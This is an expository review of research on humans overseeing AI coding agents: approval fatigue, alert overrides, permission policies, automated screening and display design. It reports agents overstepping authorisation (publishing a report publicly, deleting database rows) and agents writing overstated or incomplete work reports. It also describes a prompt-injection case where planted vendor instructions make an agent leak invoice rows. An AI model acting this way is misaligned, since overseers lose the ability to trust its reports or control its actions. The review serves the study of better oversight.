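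Another experiment casts doubt on Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only when they help people verify an AI's recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people predict incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation. A language model added an analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to that recommendation. Nobody can verify from such an analysis whether a defendant will reoffend, and showing it did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the facts were presented one at a time or all together. Li and colleagues then built an algorithm that learned from earlier participants' reactions and chose which pieces of analysis to show. With this selection, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong recommendations. The explanations helped because the algorithm selected them based on people's predicted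 reactions, even though they made the recommendations no easier to verify.

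## Repeated requests to approve or reject

A programmer supervising an AI coding agent makes many small decisions, because the agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request appears as an approval prompt, which the programmer can answer only with yes or no.

### How saying yes becomes a habit

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests over two weeks and one of them is dangerous. If a programmer reads each request for ten seconds, finding the dangerous one will take nearly three hours. Approving everything unread gives the same result 999 times out of 1,000, and the agent can carry on immediately. Refusing a request stops the work, and the programmer must then decide what the agent should do instead. If the programmer approves the dangerous request, the harm may not appear until much later. Almost everything the programmer learns from the prompts therefore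 encourages quick approval.

After enough repetitions, the programmer may click before taking in the request. In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Unlike automation bias, this doesn't require confidence in the machine, so even a programmer who thinks the agent is careless can click through its requests.

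The programmer may refuse fewer requests because they still read each one but need stronger evidence before refusing, which signal detection theory calls a higher criterion. Or they may have stopped reading the requests, in which case their sensitivity is close to zero. Telling people to be stricter could help in the first case, but in the second it would only make them refuse more requests at random.

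### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command placed among ordinary requests. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

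Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The company also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that rules on the agent's requests in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The human check was therefore weaker where the automated one had failed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

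Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is what habituation would produce, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If it did not, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

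The early figure is in some ways more troubling than the fall, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. They may have had a habit of approving prompts from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment, and rest breaks would not help with any of these.

The results also can't show whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, because the company doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if that rate also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, d' stayed at about 0.9 and testers only became more reluctant to refuse commands.

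The company had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete something they need. Everyone also saw the same kind of prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with fewer prompts, or with one that explained the command's consequences. Even so, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so most of the dangerous commands would still run even after a large improvement.

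### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and it earlier reported 93%. These rates alone are not enough to judge how carefully people read the prompts.

People's choice of settings is better evidence that prompts tire them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. People may turn off prompts that appear too often, and then lose the protection the prompts gave.

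Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. They refuse only 3% of permission requests, and the company takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others. That may be true, but users can reject a plan without having spotted a danger. They may prefer a different method, or realise from the plan that their original request was unclear. A plan also arrives before the agent has done the work, when it is easier to change course. And plans are probably much more likely than commands to have something wrong with them, so an equally attentive reviewer would reject more of them. The figure does show that users of the same product are willing to say no when a question seems worth answering.

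The company also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the whole difference can't be attributed to auto mode.

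### When the machine objects to the human

Prescribing alerts reverse the roles, because the doctor proposes a drug and the software checks it. If the software raises an alert, the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

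Programmers therefore tend to go along with the machine and doctors tend to ignore it, but both choose the answer that lets them get on with their work. Repeated requests to approve an AI's actions encourage over-reliance because approving lets the work continue, while repeated objections from an AI encourage under-reliance because dismissing them does.

The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study seem to contradict this, since they rarely overrode correct alerts and obeyed most of the false ones. But they saw only about one alert for each of six patients, and every correct alert concerned a drug that the patient should never have had. They had no time to learn that alerts are usually unimportant. Working clinicians learn this because many of their alerts have no clinical relevance, according to a review that Bell and colleagues cite.

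An override can also be the right decision. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting a drug interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. If a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, the doctor has a reason to continue them, which the software may not take into account. In other cases, the doctor may already know about the risk and have arranged blood tests to monitor it. But past safety doesn't guarantee future safety, and the study still concludes that the high override rate may leave patients inadequately protected.

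Alerts can do some good even when clinicians ignore most of them, because a doctor who overrides 80 of 100 alerts still reconsiders 20 prescriptions. Bell and colleagues found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies they reviewed, but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and patients benefited in seven of those.

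### Reminders, warnings and hard stops

Making some alerts harder to dismiss is one way to prevent habitual overrides. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software checks every outpatient prescription against a set of rules. In 2024 the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions, at three levels.

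| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 517 of 52,146 (1.0%) |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 37,039 of 68,341 (54.2%) |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,321 of 3,427 (96.9%) |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the table does not establish that force works or that reminders are useless. Most alerts about wrong doses were warnings, while the hospital had downgraded its alerts about doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug, making them reminders. Doctors may have ignored the reminders because those alerts were less important or more often mistaken. The figures show how often the system stopped a prescription, but not how often stopping it was correct, because nobody checked the alerts against an independent clinical judgment.

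One drug also strongly affected the results. When doctors ordered a steroid nasal spray for a child, the hospital's ordering system filled in a default of two sprays in each nostril. The checking software counted this as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a child, so it did not flag the double dose. Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule in April. The software had been flagging two to four wrong doses of the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray did not go out, and these made up 37% of everything the software stopped. Doctors seem to accept an alert readily when it points to a definite mistake with an obvious correction.

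The hospital also had a second human check, which was a veto window like the one in Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If a pharmacist was online when a doctor wrote a reason for ignoring a warning, the pharmacist received the reason and had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went through. Pharmacists missed the deadline in 295 of 1,384 reviews.

The strictest alert is the hard stop, which the clinician cannot simply dismiss. Penn Medicine describes a trial that randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, prescribed together with a particular antibiotic. The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes, and this happened after 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop and 13.5% without it. The university's review board nevertheless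 ended the trial after six months because the nearly hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who, as Bell and colleagues explain, needed it immediately.

A hard stop prevents habitual clicking by removing the button. But whoever wrote the rule then decides cases they have never seen, including the exceptions. This is easier to defend when a delay does little damage. Claude Code has a similar block on sending code or passwords to outside destinations. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to get past it, which usually takes a programmer a minute, whereas a patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait.

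### Fewer and better-placed checks

If people stop reading because there are too many prompts, designers could show fewer. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put the remaining checks so that a task takes as little time as possible. They began by watching eight people use existing agents, most of which carry out a whole task before asking the user to check it. Seven of the eight disliked this. When the result was wrong, participants typically searched step by step from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

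A check in the middle of the task limits how much the agent has to redo. Suppose an agent fills a shopping basket in eight steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent runs eight steps and then repeats seven, which takes 300 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent runs four steps, repeats three and then runs the last four, which takes 220 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes less than 80 seconds, but it would save no time if the mistake were at step 8.

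The position of the mistake isn't known in advance, so the model uses probabilities. For each possible position of the next check, it adds up:

- the time the user needs to look at the result;
- the expected time to finish the task if everything so far is right;
- the expected time to find the first mistake, redo the work and finish the task if something is wrong.

It weights the last two by how likely they are and picks the position with the lowest total. Each total depends on the checks that come later, so the calculation starts at the final step and works backwards.

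Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

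This is good evidence that a few intermediate checks save time compared with one at the end. It is weaker evidence about whether people catch more errors, because the experiment measured time, and mistakes had no consequence except delay. No group approved every step, so the experiment did not test whether fewer prompts prevent habituation.

There is still some reason to expect that they would. The shopping agent got each step right with a probability of 0.875. A prompt after every step would reveal a new mistake 12.5% of the time, while a check after every four steps would reveal one 41% of the time (1 − 0.875⁴), often enough to give people good reason to keep looking.

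However reliable an agent is, a person has to check any step that cannot be undone before the agent takes it. For an agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 steps, a model that minimises time would schedule very few checks, because redoing the occasional failure adds little time on average. But if the failure wipes a database, redoing the step would not restore the data. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

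### Rules written in advance

People could also write rules in advance instead of answering each request. Someone who never wants an agent to read their private messages could write a rule forbidding it, and would then not have to notice the request when they are busy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry.

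All of them supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks. The seven included reading bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the group, including all seven that went too far. A third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

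| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model screened first (44) | Wrote own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve or reject each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between them and the screened group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gaps were similar without them.

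The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the 245 excessive actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of these. Only 15 of the 245 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why they approved so many when asked. Selection could explain part of the high approval rate, because people inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But selection cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, since that figure includes the actions stopped by "never" rules. Participants may have felt that they had already dealt with safety by writing the rules, or they may have taken each prompt as a sign that the rules were working. The experiment did not test either explanation.

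Participants often acted against their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day began, they had said how the assistant should handle several example actions. In 56 cases, an action that a participant had answered "never" to later came up as a prompt, and the participant approved it in 24 of them.

Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because the categories were broad and a "never" rule could block something useful, which happened 11 times. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule would have stopped two excessive actions without blocking anything necessary, but participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule. Actions that go beyond the task are also not always harmful. For example, most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a real traveller might welcome.

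Claude Code's users, by contrast, write their rules after the prompts have begun to annoy them, and many of the rules allow far too much. Yan suggests that a system could instead learn narrower rules from a person's repeated decisions, for example by offering to allow messages to one recipient. Applying rules accurately is also difficult. When Yan built software to match rules like these to real tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

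### Automated screening

A system can use a second AI model, rather than rules written by users, to decide which requests a person needs to see. Auto mode works this way. Anthropic found that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

At those rates, 1,000 actions of which 10 are bad would produce about 12 alarms, 8 for bad actions and 4 for harmless ones. Someone who reviewed only the flagged actions would find a real problem in two out of three, instead of one in a hundred, and would have time to read each properly. The other two bad actions would run without review.

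A more cautious screen would miss fewer unauthorised actions. Auto mode begins with a fast filter that missed 6.6% of them but also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. If a person replaced the second stage, they would see about 93 requests, 9 of them bad. The designer can thus trade missed dangers against the number of prompts, but every extra prompt brings back some of the original problem.

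Yan's experiment partly tests whether people judge better when a larger share of requests deserve refusal. Excessive actions made up 39% of the prompts for participants asked about every action and 70% for those with the screening model. The second group nevertheless blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions, 53.9% against 59.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement expected from better-targeted prompts. A session of 18 decisions may have been too short to cause fatigue that screening could relieve. People may also have assumed that the model would have stopped anything really objectionable.

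Auto mode usually doesn't involve the user. When it blocks an action, it gives the reason to Claude, which looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. In one incident inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

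The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. When it makes a mistake, it has usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is well placed to settle that kind of doubt, so asking them a short question might be more useful than making another guess at what they meant.

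Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users would probably be more careful with their own systems than the paid testers were in a test environment, but the experiment did not measure how much more careful.

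## What an approval request tells the overseer

Even a user who reads every approval prompt can judge only what the prompt shows, which is often a single command or file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI agents, describes six design choices in runtime approval, including how much information the user sees when deciding and which answers the user can give. An experiment can vary the information alone by keeping the answers fixed at allow and refuse.

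### A harmless request that breaks a rule

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

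The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To spot the problem, the overseer must know that the user allowed only totals to be sent, and that the agent built this file from the rows behind the totals. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because the overseer can detect it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A payment to a prohibited recipient would be a local violation, visible in the request itself.

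People's reading habits offer little protection here. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully. About 32% focused on the named file and 25% on the command or title. In the invoice case, these are an ordinary file name and an ordinary email. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This preference is sensible for any single request, but an agent has to read private data before it can leak it. Refusing read access wouldn't have solved the invoice problem, because the agent needed the rows to work out the totals.

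### Four displays for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested how much an overseer needs to see to catch such cases. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The simplest display showed a short description of the action. A more detailed one showed the exact tool, file and recipient. The full log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order.

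The consequence display contained the same facts as the full log, arranged around the effect of the proposed action. The user's restriction appeared at the top, word for word. A statement just above the buttons began with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by where the agent would send it. Volunteers could open the recorded events behind the statement. This was a status display because it never identified the action as a violation, so volunteers had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves.

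| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d' | c | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Exact details helped, but volunteers who had them still approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Yan's participants also approved many excessive actions, even though every prompt described the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language.

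The d' and c columns are calculated from the raw counts, counting a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. With the short description, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 benign ones. Z(54/120) is −0.126 and Z(10/120) is −1.383, so d' is 1.26 and c is 0.75. With the consequence display, they refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 benign ones, which gives a d' of 1.77 and a c of 0.19. With this display, volunteers were better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones and needed less evidence before refusing.

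The change in c accounts for more of the fall in unsafe approvals. If only c had changed, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, and benign approvals from 92% to about 79%. If only d' had changed, unsafe approvals would have fallen to about 45%, and benign approvals would have risen to about 95%. The change in c is also better established. A rough calculation gives a fall in c of between 0.3 and 0.8, and a rise in d' of between just below zero and 1.1. The calculation treats every decision as independent, so the true ranges are wider.

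When half of the requests are unsafe, refusing more readily causes few wrongful refusals for each extra unsafe action caught. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe, the consequence display would catch about three more unsafe actions than the short description, at the rates in the experiment, but would cause about 58 more wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Leaking a client's invoices probably does, but many of the things people ask agents not to do are less serious. Habituation would probably change the rates too.

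### More information or better organisation

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. Replacing the short description with the full log cut them by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganising the log around the consequence cut them by a further 8.3. Adjusting for differences between people and scenarios changed the second estimate to a 7.9-point fall, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The consequence display may therefore be no better than the full log at preventing unsafe approvals.

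The evidence that it saves time is a little stronger. The median decision was about five seconds faster than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). Volunteers also answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), but that difference too could be due to chance.

The consequence display had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe a file that passes through several others on its way out, and that a small diagram of the file's history might work better, though they have not tested one.

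Volunteers took at least twice as long with either of the fuller displays as with the short description, and rated both much more demanding. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the consequence display and 27 with the short description. The extra reading could itself contribute to approval fatigue, but nobody in the experiment saw enough requests to test this.

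### Checking without finding the fault

A fuller display helps only if the overseer recognises the problem once the evidence is available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit its code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers controlled whether the code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

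Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned very little.

Almost all of them had done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and the defect was ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal this, and neither does testing cancelled charges, although that is a sensible test. Entering a charge and an equal refund reveals the defect, because the balance should then be zero.

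Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the process failed in each of the 43 tasks:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory check | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

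In 34 of the 43 tasks, participants never produced the evidence they needed. A longer record of the agent's actions would do little to help them, but a list of the requirements that no check had covered might do more. Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but did not test it. Such a list would not have helped the participants who misread the evidence they had.

Participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, after seeing how their earlier code had performed, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

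The tasks were short and nothing depended on the results, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how many defects programmers miss at work.

### Making an agent's log easier to read

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people find errors in the log of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

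The study began with the agent's existing display, which lists its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive. One task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

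The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the log. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

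Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show that the agent went to the right website without showing that it misread the page. But participants struggled with the checklist when they could not see how its items fitted into the process.

The final design therefore linked each checklist item to the relevant part of the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared this design with the existing display across 96 judgments, half made with each.

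| | Existing display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, though the interval for that effect includes no difference. They did not find more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display, but that comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per display, and its interval barely excludes zero.

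The checklist may have caused this false confidence by putting a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's log reported as met. The researchers added the ticks by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong, so participants could see a tick beside a requirement that the agent had not met. One participant said that a tick looked like complete certainty.

Few studies have tested log displays on people, and those studies are small. *TraceView* (2026), for example, presents a tool for visualising how an agent repairs a program. Five researchers gave feedback on the tool's design, but the evaluation was not meant to measure whether the tool helps people catch errors.

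### When the summary is wrong

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used an agent to order pizza and side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. Rearranging the log would not have revealed the mistake, because the log itself was wrong.

Agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, overstated success was by far the most common kind.

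In one of their examples, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and assured the developer that the tables would now exist. But the routine the new code relied on discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. Someone who read the agent's summary and looked at the changed lines could easily have approved the fix.

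Summaries can also mislead by omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their actions in 5,851 developer sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened. But the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not treat a report that omitted a lot as a warning.

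They also found that the further an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan relative to what it had done. This is a problem for overseers who approved the plan, because they may read a report of the work they expected when the agent did something quite different. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew on the same public collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues. Most of the sessions were with Claude Code, so their findings may not hold equally for other agents.

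In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of practitioners doubted whether agents do what they claim. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have made a change but doesn't show it. But such doubts are useful to an overseer only if they can check something other than the agent's own account.

### Links to independently recorded events

The software that runs an agent can record each command as it happens, along with its result. The agent doesn't write this record, so a false belief about what it has done cannot change the entries. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence display on such a record. Their software also tracks the ancestry of every file, meaning the data that went into it. If the agent creates a file from several inputs, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

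L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

Here L stands for a file's ancestry. In the invoice case, report.csv has the raw rows in its ancestry, and renaming the file or copying it into another doesn't remove them. A genuine file of totals would have them too, so the software also has to check how the agent derived the contents. It classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

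The volunteers always saw accurate consequence statements, but the software that has to produce them makes mistakes. On 120 test cases with a violation, it detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

If the display misses a violation, it could be worse than no display, because the overseer would see an orderly account of a harmless consequence and might look less closely than they would at a bare log. Medical students in a study by Lyell and colleagues did worse with faulty alerts than with no alerts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the danger and recommend testing whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that test, the case for the links rests on the plausible argument that they give the overseer an easy way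 to discover that a statement is false. The links don't help an overseer who never opens them, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants skip some of the screenshots behind a claim when there were several.

The same software can also block actions itself. With one of the two agents tested, blocking both violations and unknowns cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and send the unknowns to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The overseer would then see fewer requests, each with a specific question.

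Automated checks can also test an agent's final report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% at separating faithful from unfaithful reports, on a measure that weights the two kinds equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

In a long run, the overseer may also not know which of several thousand events deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising the record into a graph. A program divides the record into pieces of evidence, each with a reference to its source. It combines the user's requests, the agent's actions and their results into single activities, then groups related activities and links them. No language model helps build the graph, so none can invent an entry.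 A language model then reads the finished graph and picks out decisions that the user should verify.

In one example, an agent's tests of its connection to an online service passed. The review traced this to a stored response and found no live request, so it reported to the user that the connection was still unverified. Without the review, the agent had not disclosed this.

Sun and colleagues also tested eight models on programs in which someone had changed a documented behaviour without causing any existing test to fail, much like the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. The graph helped the models find the changed code much more than it helped them explain what the change did. Their average score for locating the code rose from 0.41 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their score for explaining the change rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. All of these scores are for AI reviewers,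 and Sun and colleagues have not tested whether people who receive the findings make better decisions.

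## Evidence shown without a verdict

An AI system can find the records relevant to a decision and pass them to the overseer without adding a conclusion. Unlike a status display, this evidence-only display shows the records themselves rather than the system's description of them.

### How much the AI selects

In the welfare office, the caseworker could receive the claimant's whole file, but if it runs to 60 pages, the two conflicting dates of birth may be 40 pages apart. The AI could instead pick out the payroll entry, the claim form and the employer's address. The caseworker can compare three items in a minute, but will notice the mismatch only if the AI has picked pages that show both dates.

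A more elaborate display sorts the items by option, listing the matching name as a reason to stop the payments and the different dates of birth as a reason to continue them. This saves the caseworker some thinking, but the AI now determines which option each item supports as well as which items matter.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

The most thorough test of AI-selected evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot had written in answer to real users. Specially trained raters had already judged each of the 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used those judgments as the correct answers.

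The assistant was another Gemini model, trained to check a sentence in five steps. Given a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it would:

1. split the sentence into separate claims (strawberries contain vitamin C, and they contain a lot of it compared with what people need);
2. search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim;
3. select the most useful quotes, such as a database entry giving 58.8 mg per 100 g and a health site recommending 40 mg a day;
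4. explain what the quotes imply about each claim;
5. give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

A program checked that every quote appeared word for word in the search results, so the assistant could not invent quotes, though it could still choose them badly.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The confidence score was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. These scores were fairly accurate, in that the assistant was right more often when more of its runs agreed.

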